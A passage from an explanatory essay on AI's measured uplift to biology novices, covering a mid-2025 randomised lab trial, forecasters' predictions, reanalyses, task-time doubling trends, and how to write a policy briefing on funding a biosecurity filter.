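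The pandemic also shows the danger of extending a curve too far. In late March 2020, American cases were doubling every three days, a pace that could last only weeks. The trend was a good reason to act at once, but it was useless for forecasting cases that summer. The blog post's analogy doesn't establish whether forecasting AI for 2028 is more like acting on the trend in March or extending it to the summer.

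Schrittwieser also didn't pick his example at random from steep trends, and self-driving cars would have supported the opposite conclusion. At a conference before 2018, Meikle asked the AI researcher Stuart Russell when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Russell, who called himself more pessimistic than most experts, said probably not until 2025 or 2030. The median answer of 100 people on Mechanical Turk was 2055. 2025 has passed and people still drive nearly all the miles, so the public's caution looks better than it did.

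People forget what they expected, so memory is a poor way to judge such cases. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Kucharski recommends writing down predictions and comparing them with what happens. He wonders how much better the debate over COVID-19 would have been if policymakers and commentators had done this routinely. The method works well for time horizons. A commentator who thinks the trend is about to break could publish the time horizon they expect a year from now and their reason, and readers could check both.

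## What does a study that finds little uplift say about later models?

Before the results came in from the main laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with biology, a panel of superforecasters and specialists predicted them. Their median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks. In the trial, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of novices who had only the internet.

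The trial is good evidence that the models available in mid-2025 gave novices no large advantage, but it is much weaker evidence about later models. Wrong advice caused part of the failure, and newer models avoid several of those mistakes. Also, when a job has several steps, the share of people who finish all of them can stay low while each step gets easier, and then rise quickly.

### The summer 2025 trial

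*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet with AI blocked.

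Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a low-risk virus, which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests, so the classifiers cannot explain the result.

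The table shows the share of each group that succeeded, using the figures in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
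| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

Four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks, so the difference in the top row is one person. The AI group did better at four of the five separate tasks, but only the gap in growing cells came close to statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that gap was wider (80% against 62.5%) and significant, but this comparison is less reliable because having AI may affect who gives up. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

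Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Those 21 results are not independent, because people must complete the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones. A lead at the beginning of a task therefore tends to show up at every later step.

Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical analysis that they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances, but a modest benefit fits the data best.

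The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect because so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to do so. At the success rates they saw, a true doubling of the odds of finishing would have given a significant result only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. The AI group's underlying success rate was still probably far below the planned 40%, because only four of its 77 members succeeded, which gives a plausible range of about 1% to 13%.

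### Models that came out during the trial

Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior researchers, writes that four new frontier models appeared during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, too late to affect much of their work.

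The results came out in February 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Righetti says the study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, which helps explain the apparent lack of newer trials. In the fifteen months since the participants finished, time horizons on software tasks would have grown about fivefold even at the slowest of METR's doubling times, but nobody knows how much of that growth would help a beginner in a laboratory.

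Users change too, and after another year of relying on AI they may ask better questions. Righetti notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models identify what had gone wrong. But within the AI group, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This may be because heavy use does not help, or because people who were struggling asked for help more often.

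Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that laboratory technique is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

### What forecasters expected, and what they expect now

Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the Forecasting Research Institute (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The last column of the table divides each group's median forecast for novices with AI by its forecast for novices without AI.

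| | Internet only | AI and internet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, mostly because they overestimated what novices could do without AI. They expected 30% of novices to finish unaided, more than four times the actual share. They expected AI to raise that figure by only a third, which is close to the trial's estimate of a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task. The superforecasters estimated the novices' unaided ability well but expected AI to double it. These groups of forecasters were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

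Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI models' test scores, but this panel guessed too high, probably because many of its members had taken strong scores on biology tests as a sign of what novices could do with AI. Righetti writes that the trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from the test results alone.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 learned the result, saw one another's forecasts and answered again. They now predicted that 7% of the AI group would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. That increase is about 12% a year, or a doubling roughly every six years. AI systems' scores on many tests have risen far faster.

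The forecasters may have predicted this slow growth because they concluded, after careful thought, that test scores will keep rising without helping novices much. They may also have anchored on the 5.2% figure, which they had just learned. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. Parry and colleagues themselves wonder whether the results of a new trial would outpace the forecasts, as benchmark scores often have.

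The forecasters also agreed more closely than the data justify. For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. If the true rate were 7%, more than nine in ten trials of that size would have between two and nine finishers (3% to 12%), varying by chance alone. The narrow range of forecasts shows agreement about the most likely figure, not the range of results to expect.

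Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After learning the trial's result, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a trial of newer models in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished, the forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.7%. They were therefore willing to revise their estimates again if a later trial found a different result.

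### How much of the failure came from bad advice

Before November 2026, people drew two opposite lessons from the trial. Some concluded that better models would not help much, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by doing a job and can't easily put into words. Others concluded that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) checked both explanations against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

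Their team, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, focused on assembling DNA. People start that task by planning which materials and method to use, which they can do entirely on a computer. AI should be most useful at this stage.

The original analysis made planning look easier than it was. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those apparently requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to be the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were correct. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the right materials with the wrong method. That left at most 29 people who could have succeeded in the hands-on part.

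The success rate at the bench therefore depends heavily on how many people had a workable plan. It is 21% if all 56 did, and 41% if only 29 did. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit because some of the people with a bad plan might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who planned correctly may also have been more careful in general, and so better at the practical work.

When Hong and colleagues read the transcripts, they noticed that the models often gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, another senior researcher on the trial, told Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A specialist might have caught these errors, but a beginner has little to check an answer against and may spend days on an experiment that could never have worked.

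Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. Their evidence is more direct than a rising test score because it concerns the decisions these participants got wrong. But it covers only the models' advice, and nobody has observed a new group of novices acting on the improved advice.

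To estimate roughly how much good planning might help, suppose that newer models had given all 60 people a workable plan and that 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 people would have assembled the DNA instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. The share who finished all three core tasks would have risen less. Only 14 of the 77 people in the AI group produced a virus, so at most 14 (18%) could have finished all three tasks even if everyone had assembled the DNA correctly.

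Wrong advice from AI cannot account for all the difficulty either, since only 18% of people without AI completed the DNA task. Counting the plans in their notebooks the same way would show whether AI made bad planning more common or whether novices plan badly whatever source they use.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio argue more broadly that biosecurity professionals should not rely on inexperience for protection, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Mak also worked on the reanalysis, so the two pieces are not independent. The trial supports their view for growing cells, which 55% of the internet group managed, although researchers had expected it to be hard to learn without a mentor. It gives less support for the other two core tasks, which more than four in five people in each group failed.

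### Better scores on a computer

Novices gain much more from AI when the whole task takes place on a screen. Scale AI, which provides data and testing to AI developers, worked with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley to study novices answering difficult biology questions. Novices with AI consistently did better than those with only internet search, and on several tests they did better than trained experts.

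The headline figure was a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got about five questions in six wrong. That is a 3.4-fold increase, so the 4.16 figure presumably comes from comparing odds or from a statistical adjustment. The post also objects that results were noisiest on the only task that directly tested dual-use ability, meaning ability that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.

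These objections affect how impressive the result is, but not its direction. A fourfold gain is large even from a low level, and if accuracy multiplied again it would no longer be low. A more important objection for forecasting uplift is that nobody in the study used any equipment. Many novices with AI also got the planning of the DNA task wrong, though it too was computer work, so a good average score on questions does not ensure a good plan on a particular day.

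Novices also seem to lose much of what the models could give them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 22%, Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28%. The latest models scored 55–61% alone. Some of that gap may exist because the novices used older models. A novice who copied a model's answers would have matched its score, so the rest must come from how the novices used the models, for instance asking vague questions or rejecting good advice.

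A rising test score can therefore overstate the growth in uplift. If a new model scores twice as high but novices still find it just as hard to describe their problem, much of the improvement won't reach them. Uplift could also rise faster than the scores if new models become better at interpreting confused questions, as Rodriguez and colleagues found. That would narrow the gap between what the model can do and what novices get from it, so uplift could grow even after scores had reached their ceiling.

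Developers of the newer laboratory tests acknowledge some of the differences between their scores and results in a real lab. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) checks models' plans for assembling DNA partly with a simulator. It states that it does not directly measure whether models improve experimental results, because a simulator cannot reproduce every variation in materials and handling. The test also gives the model a single request, whereas a scientist would normally go back and forth with it, so the score could understate a model's practical value as easily as overstate it.

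Other tests show which parts of the work remain difficult for models. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), models did better when they had to draw conclusions from experimental evidence than when they needed an expert's feel for the best approach. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes 100 routine tasks that OpenAI built from raw laboratory data because existing tests use charts and images that scientists had chosen for publication. Everyday work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. A model may therefore improve more slowly on a novice's blurred photographs than on published images.

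All of these scores are proxies for uplift, and their trends predict uplift when they measure what holds people back. If novices fail mainly because they get bad plans, models with better planning scores should soon help more of them succeed. If they fail because their technique is poor, planning scores can rise for years with little effect on how many succeed. Rodriguez and colleagues found both problems in the DNA task. Thirty-one people had no workable plan, and 17 of the 29 who had one still failed.

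### Why a flat result can change quickly

Finishing the core tasks meant succeeding three times, and the chance of that can rise much faster than the chance of succeeding once. Suppose, for simplicity, that a job has three equally hard steps and that success at one does not affect the others. If p is the chance of success at each step, the chance of finishing is p × p × p. The table applies this to 77 people, the size of the AI group in the trial.

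| Success at each step | Share who finish | People who finish, out of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | About 1 |
| 40% | 6.4% | 5 |
| 60% | 21.6% | 17 |
| 80% | 51.2% | 39 |

Each row adds the same 20 percentage points to every step. Going from 20% to 40% adds about four finishers, which could look like chance in a trial of this size. The next increase adds 12 people, and the one after that adds 23. So a group that finishes 6% of the time may be one moderate improvement away from 22%. It may equally stay at 6%, since the arithmetic shows only how the total changes if the steps improve.

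This pattern is not exponential growth, though it can look like compounding, and it has no doubling time that a forecaster could extend. A reader who sees 0.8% and then 6.4% and assumes another eightfold increase would predict 51% for the next row, but the value there is 22%.

More steps make the effect stronger. If people have an 80% chance of success on each of ten steps, only 11% finish all ten, compared with 35% if the chance is 90%. A real project to build a virus would require obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and using the product of one task in the next, all of which Hong and colleagues left out of their trial. The finishing rate for the full job would be lower than in the trial, and it might stay near zero for longer before it began to rise.

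The independence assumption did not hold in the trial. Multiplying the AI group's three success rates (69%, 16% and 18%) predicts that about 2% would finish, but 5.2% did. The same calculation for the internet group predicts about 1%, but 6.6% finished. The same people tended to succeed at several steps, partly because participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus, and probably also because some people were more able or persistent than others.

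Gains at each step multiply less when success is clustered. In the extreme case where the same people succeed at every step, the share who finish equals the share who succeed at any one step, so it rises from 40% to 60%. The trial lies somewhere between this case and the table, so an estimate of how fast the finishing rate could rise would have to allow for both multiplication and clustering.

A single hard step can also keep the overall success rate low. If the success rates for two steps rise from 40% to 90% and the third stays at 40%, 32% of people finish all three. Further work on the two easier steps could raise that to 40% at most. Anyone who wants early warning of rising uplift should therefore track the success rate at each step, especially the hardest, as well as the final total. The trial's small advantages at single steps could be an early sign of rising uplift, or they could be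 the whole benefit that AI has to offer novices, and we can't tell which from results at a single date.

### An uplift trial that researchers repeated

Researchers have measured uplift in software more than once. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed experienced programmers down, and in its 2026 follow-up, newer models appeared to speed them up. Anyone who took the 2025 result as a lasting fact about AI and programming had reason to reconsider within about a year.

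The follow-up supports the claim that uplift grew but gives a poor estimate of its size, because some programmers avoided working without AI or kept tasks that suited AI out of the study.

Biologists could avoid part of this problem. Active Site assigned the tasks, so participants could not withhold those that suited AI. It also blocked AI on the study's devices and paid people by the hour. Four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. But people willing to risk being assigned to eight weeks in a laboratory without AI might increasingly differ from those who refused.

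Researchers who repeat the study would at least have a written prediction to test. If the forecasters' 7% for 2026 is right, ten or more people in an AI group of 77 would finish by chance only about one time in 24. The researchers would need to recruit a new internet group at the same time, since the share of novices who finish without AI may differ from 2025's 6.6%.

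## How can one briefing carry both a small current effect and a steep trend?

Officials must decide on safeguards before anyone repeats the biology trial. They have one small measured effect and several steep curves for other kinds of work, and experts disagree about whether the effect or the curves should guide policy. A one-page briefing can include both if its writer separates measurement from inference and calculates the compound growth for the reader.

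### Waiting for measured effects

*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), a think-tank post from the Foundation for American Innovation, names the two camps and sides with the extrapolators. Empiricists want to judge AI by its effects on real work. Naam, who compared company data with METR's chart, says people in the field should now stop being "AI theorists" and become "AI empiricists". He argues that forecasters built their models before any company had published data on real use, and that they should update them now that some have.

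Naam is writing about forecasts, but applied to policy, his view becomes a rule that governments should restrict AI only after researchers have measured a harmful effect. Test scores have overstated practical help more than once, which is good evidence for this kind of caution. Novices in the biology trial gained far less than experts had expected from the models' scores, and AI slowed down the experienced programmers METR studied in 2025. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, in which researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

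Acting early also has drawbacks. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions will block some harmless ones too, which hinders scientists. Governments find it hard to withdraw a rule once people have organised their work around it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, warns that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work.

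### Building before the need is proven

The same experts give equal weight to the opposite risk. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a government that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The experts call the choice between these two risks the "evidence dilemma", and they do not recommend a way out of it because their remit excludes policy advice.

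Luca Righetti helped run the trial that empiricists cite, and he thinks it points to a lower current risk than most experts had assumed. But in his post for METR, he recommends that companies develop safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need for them. He separates the question of when a company should start building a safeguard from the question of when it has to work reliably. A trial can answer the second question, but its result comes too late to answer the first. The filters that companies now use against requests about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons probably took months to build. Switching filters on early also gives companies time to find and reduce mistaken refusals.

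Separating the decision to build a safeguard from the decision to use it removes much of the disagreement. An empiricist can accept spending money on a filter before anyone has to use it, and an extrapolator can accept that a steep curve alone does not justify making it compulsory. They can still disagree about how much to spend and about irreversible decisions. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial result. But if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and strip out the safeguards. Righetti's plan relies on trials whose results arrive after a model's release, so he limits it to releases that companies can still change.

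Some governments and companies are already taking early precautions. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million. In the same article, Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, says that nobody knows exactly how fast AI will advance in biology, but that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now".

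Extrapolators sometimes claim too much. The Foundation for American Innovation blames "exponential blindness" for people's repeated underestimates of AI, citing a University of Pennsylvania paper that argued METR's curve was about to flatten. OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the trend on the same day. Those models were good evidence that growth was not ending yet, but they could not show how long it would last. Forecasts can also overestimate progress. In August 2025, Greenblatt revisited arguments for very fast progress that he had found reasonably compelling (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). If they had been right, the time horizon might have reached eight hours by that month, but it had not.

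### Why officials may respond late

Officials who underestimate growth will tend to wait too long to act. In *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022) propose that the law systematically responds late to anything that grows exponentially. Officials may underestimate the growth themselves, or understand it but answer to voters who do not. Researchers have not separated these explanations, and Teichman and Zamir say that nobody can make strong causal claims about how the bias affects policy.

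Teichman and Zamir's main example is the spring of 2020. They cite a simulation of New York City in which the actual timing of social distancing led to about 203,000 confirmed cases by the end of May. Starting a week earlier would have cut that to 41,000, and starting a week later would have raised it to 1.4 million. Each week of delay multiplied the cases by five to seven, which is equivalent to doubling every two and a half to three days. They accept that exponential growth bias is only one possible reason for the delay. Closing schools does harm at any growth rate, so a mayor who understands the curve may still hesitate.

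Even at METR's shortest doubling time, 89 days, an AI time horizon takes six months to grow as much as those cases did in about six days. But governments also take much longer to write a law on a new technology than to close schools.

Teichman and Zamir want governments to rely more on expert bodies that use data and mathematical models. They cite an April 2020 survey that asked experts and members of the public to forecast the number of British COVID-19 cases by the end of the year. The median forecast was 4 million among experts and 250,000 among the public. Teichman and Zamir put the actual number at about 6.4 million, so both forecasts were too low, but the experts' was much closer.

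Teichman and Zamir's favoured model is Britain's Climate Change Committee, which Parliament created in 2008. It advises on the country's long-term emissions target and on a limit for each five-year period, and elected politicians decide. Teichman and Zamir also see a role for judges. When a government acts early against a fast-growing threat, the threat still looks small, so a court may wrongly find a strict measure excessive. Courts can also push slow governments to act, as the highest courts in Germany and the Netherlands did over carbon emissions.

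Early data seldom show whether growth is exponential, so Teichman and Zamir advise monitoring fast growth closely until the pattern is clearer, rather than treating every case as an emergency. They mention AI only briefly, as a technology whose risks may outpace regulation.

### A briefing, one paragraph at a time

The example briefing below is for an official who has to decide in late November 2026 whether to fund a filter that stops AI models from answering dangerous biology questions. Engineers would need six months to build the filter. The briefing opens with the current level.

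> In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks. Of those who had AI models from mid-2025, 5% finished the three core tasks, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. In a separate computer-based study, AI raised novices' accuracy on difficult biology questions from about 5% to 17%.

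The date and the model generation come first because the result goes out of date quickly. Nearly eight months passed between the trial's first session and the publication of its results. Over that period, a time horizon that doubles every 207 days grows 2.2-fold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 6.3-fold.

The briefing gives the shares of participants who finished because readers can mistake "no significant difference" for "no effect". Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and conclude that policy has to adapt as researchers collect new evidence.

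The briefing includes the last sentence because AI helped novices much more on computer tasks than in the lab. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports the gain as an odds ratio, which readers could mistake for a ratio of scores, so the briefing uses the two percentages. AI did not help on every test in that study. On a long-form virology test, novices with AI scored 0.53 and novices without it scored 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

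The second paragraph gives the trend.

> METR's latest estimate is that the length of software tasks the best public AI models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every 3.6 months. Estimates for other periods and sets of tasks range from about three to seven months.

The writer uses a doubling time because the students in the Swiss epidemic experiment made much better estimates from doubling times than from daily percentages. The range matters because the figure keeps changing, and an official who saw only one estimate would not know how different the next might be. In August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. By January 2026, METR's figure for the whole period since 2024 was 89 days, partly because it had changed its tasks.

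Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models, but companies have newer ones that they have not released. The pace of improvement may also be changing. According to Infobae, METR judged that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

The third paragraph deals with the connection between the first two.

Nobody has measured how fast AI's help to novices in biology is growing, so the doubling times above do not apply to it. The claim that this help has grown since 2025 is an inference. Newer models avoid some of the mistakes that misled novices in the trial, but forecasters who know the 2025 result expect a repeat of the trial with 2026 models to give much the same result.

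The evidence about mistakes comes from Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the trial. The forecasters' view is the best evidence against rapid growth, and a briefing that gave an official only the reasons to expect growth would be advocacy.

The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the weak connection between how models perform on tests before release and how useful or risky they are in practice. Tests can overstate or understate a model's usefulness or risk. Righetti points out that a trial can understate what a model makes possible, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it and others may need months to build tools around it.

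The fourth paragraph turns the trend into dates. If a safeguard takes L days to build and a quantity doubles every d days, then while engineers are working the quantity grows by a factor of

2^(L / d)

The latest safe day to start depends on how far away the threshold is, and it comes

d × log₂(threshold / current level) − L

days from now. The table uses a build time of six months, a current time horizon of one working week (40 hours) and a threshold of four working weeks (160 hours), which is two doublings away.

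| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Time to reach the threshold | Latest start for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 1.8-fold | 13.6 months | In 7.6 months |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 8 months | In 2 months |
| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 7.2 months | In 5 weeks |
| 89 days | 4.1-fold | 5.8 months | 5 days ago |

All these rates are for time horizons, mostly on software tasks. None of them describes biology.

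> If the trend continues, the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time will grow from about one working week to four in 6 to 14 months. The filter takes six months to build. At the fastest estimated rate, models would pass four weeks just before the filter was ready, even if engineers started now. At the slowest, engineers could wait seven months to start and still finish before models reached four weeks. These dates are not estimates of when AI will help novices in a laboratory.

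Swiss students judged the benefit of a protective measure much more accurately when asked about time than when asked about numbers of infections. For loans, Teichman and Zamir recommend that lenders state the cost in dollars, because borrowers who learn only the interest rate have to calculate the cost themselves and often get it badly wrong. An official who learns only a doubling time also has to calculate what it means for case numbers, and can make the same kind of mistake.

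The current level is uncertain too, because METR had to estimate how long people would need for most of its longest tasks. If the true horizon is 20 hours rather than 40, the models need one more doubling, which delays every projected date by three months at the fastest rate and almost seven at the slowest.

Four working weeks is an arbitrary threshold, used here to show the method. In a real briefing, the writer should say who chose the threshold and why it matters for the decision. The most relevant threshold would be a stated amount of uplift in a laboratory trial. Nobody can estimate when that threshold will be reached, because researchers have measured uplift in such a trial only once. The dates for software are still a useful reminder of how much the models may change while the engineers work.

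The briefing ends with advice and with the measurement that would change it.

> Pay for the filter now, and decide whether to require it once there are results from a trial of current models. If the share of novices who finish is at least 15 percentage points higher with AI than without, require the filter. If the difference is again close to zero, keep the filter in reserve and repeat the trial with later models.

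Righetti mentions 15 points as an example of a larger effect, not as a trigger. In a trial the size of the 2025 one, a gain that large would mean about 17 finishers with AI and five without. By a rough calculation, such a trial would detect a true gain of that size about four times in five. The official could choose another number, but she should choose it before the result arrives. Righetti likewise advises companies to decide in advance which results would make them deploy a safeguard.

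The advice depends on someone running the next trial. In a proposal published by METR, Righetti suggests a new trial about every six months, with cheaper tests of each model in between. At the rates in the table, time horizons would grow 1.8-fold to 4.1-fold between trials, so results would still be somewhat out of date. Righetti also suggests that when officials need constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting new participants as new models come out.

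Righetti thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such studies, more than a shortage of money. The 2025 trial cost less than one leading set of biology test questions, which he puts at $2.9 million, but more than another, which he puts at $0.4 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing another model adds little to the total.

The briefing covers only novices, so a second result near zero would be reassuring about them, but officials would need other evidence about experts. A trial of whether AI helps teams of trained scientists design new weapons would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

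### Two misleading summaries

Many readers will see only a sentence or two about these findings, and a short summary can easily lose half of them. One such summary might read:

> A randomised trial has shown that AI does not help amateurs do laboratory biology.

The present tense turns a result about mid-2025 models into a statement about AI in general, and "has shown" turns a failure to detect a benefit into proof that none exists. A version of similar length can avoid both problems:

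> In a mid-2025 trial, AI models did not measurably help novices finish a set of laboratory tasks. The trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and nobody appears to have repeated it with newer models.

A summary that reports only the curve might read:

> AI's abilities double every three months, so within a year it will be 16 times as easy for an amateur to make a virus.

This one takes the fastest available estimate and applies a rate for software to biology. The arithmetic is also meaningless for a share of people. In the trial, 5.2% of the AI group finished, and sixteen times that is 83%, which would require success at every difficult step to rise enormously. A better version says less:

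The length of software task that AI models can complete has been doubling every three to seven months. Nobody has measured whether AI's help to novices in a laboratory is growing at a similar rate.

The briefing needs both corrected versions, because the first omits how quickly models are changing and the second omits that the trial found little effect. If there is room for only two sentences, one should give the trial's result and date, and the other should give the trend and include the words "software tasks".

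### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tested some parts of this briefing in experiments about epidemics. Giving people doubling times, asking them about time gained, and helping them work through growth in steps all improved their estimates. No experiment appears to have tested any of these techniques on forecasts of AI.

The other parts are based only on reasoning. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers remember the date of a result, pay attention to a label that marks an inference, or understand a range of doubling times better than a single figure. The label is the part most likely to fail. Readers who see a small effect in biology and a three-month doubling time on the same page may combine them despite the label, and the briefing would then cause the mistake its writer meant to prevent.

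There is almost no evidence about officials either. Teichman and Zamir found one study that included officials, a 1970s experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria in which members of Pennsylvania's Joint Conservation Committee took part. They add that all the experiments on the bias examined individuals, while governments decide through committees and agencies. Cabinet discussion might correct one minister's underestimate or make everyone more confident in it.

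An inexpensive experiment could settle some of this. Researchers could give each civil servant one of three documents: the full briefing, the summary of only the trial, or the summary of only the curve. They could then ask what the trial found, how long a task models will manage in six months if the trend continues, and how much more AI will help novices in the laboratory by then. The right answer to the last question is that nobody knows. If readers of the full briefing gave a number more often than readers of the trial summary, the label would have failed.

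### The objection that this is persuasion

A critic could say that doubling times and dates make growth look more alarming than percentages do, and that anyone who chooses them for an official is trying to change her mind. The objection has some force. Governments often influence citizens with nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, but Teichman and Zamir write that people usually consider nudging policymakers inappropriate.

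Researchers can test whether some wordings bring readers closer to a correct answer. Swiss students who read doubling times estimated the number of infections more accurately, so the wording improved their understanding, whatever it did to their level of concern. Graphs of frozen lakes from climate research made people rate the impact of climate change higher, but there was no correct rating to compare theirs with. A briefing writer can defend wordings like doubling times as an aid to accuracy, but should leave out devices like the lake graphs.

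A briefing can mislead through its choice of facts even if each one is accurate. To reassure an official, a writer could correctly report that novices with AI were about 21% less likely to finish the core tasks than novices without it. To alarm her, the writer could just as correctly report that the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of 22 steps. But the first figure is based on only four people finishing with AI and five without, and the steps in the second depend on one another. Measurements of AI systems offer similar choices. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, but the number would look impressive in a briefing.

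The writer can guard against this by choosing the format before seeing the results and keeping it when the results change. If the doubling time lengthened to 14 months, the same format would produce a less alarming briefing, with 1.3-fold growth during the six months of building and more than two years to reach the threshold. A writer who would then drop the doubling time was using it to persuade. Righetti's practice of recording forecasts before a trial protects against the same temptation. An expert body like the Climate Change Committee could set the format and ask both an empiricist and an extrapolator to check each edition.

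Leaving out the trend would not make the briefing neutral, because the official would have only a level from the summer of 2025 and might assume that it still holds. The advice is harder to defend as neutral, because it depends on how someone weighs the cost of building an unnecessary filter against the harm of not having one when it is needed. Experts can estimate both, but Teichman and Zamir would leave the weighing to elected politicians. The writer could therefore put the advice on a separate page, so that an official who weighs the two differently can still use the rest.
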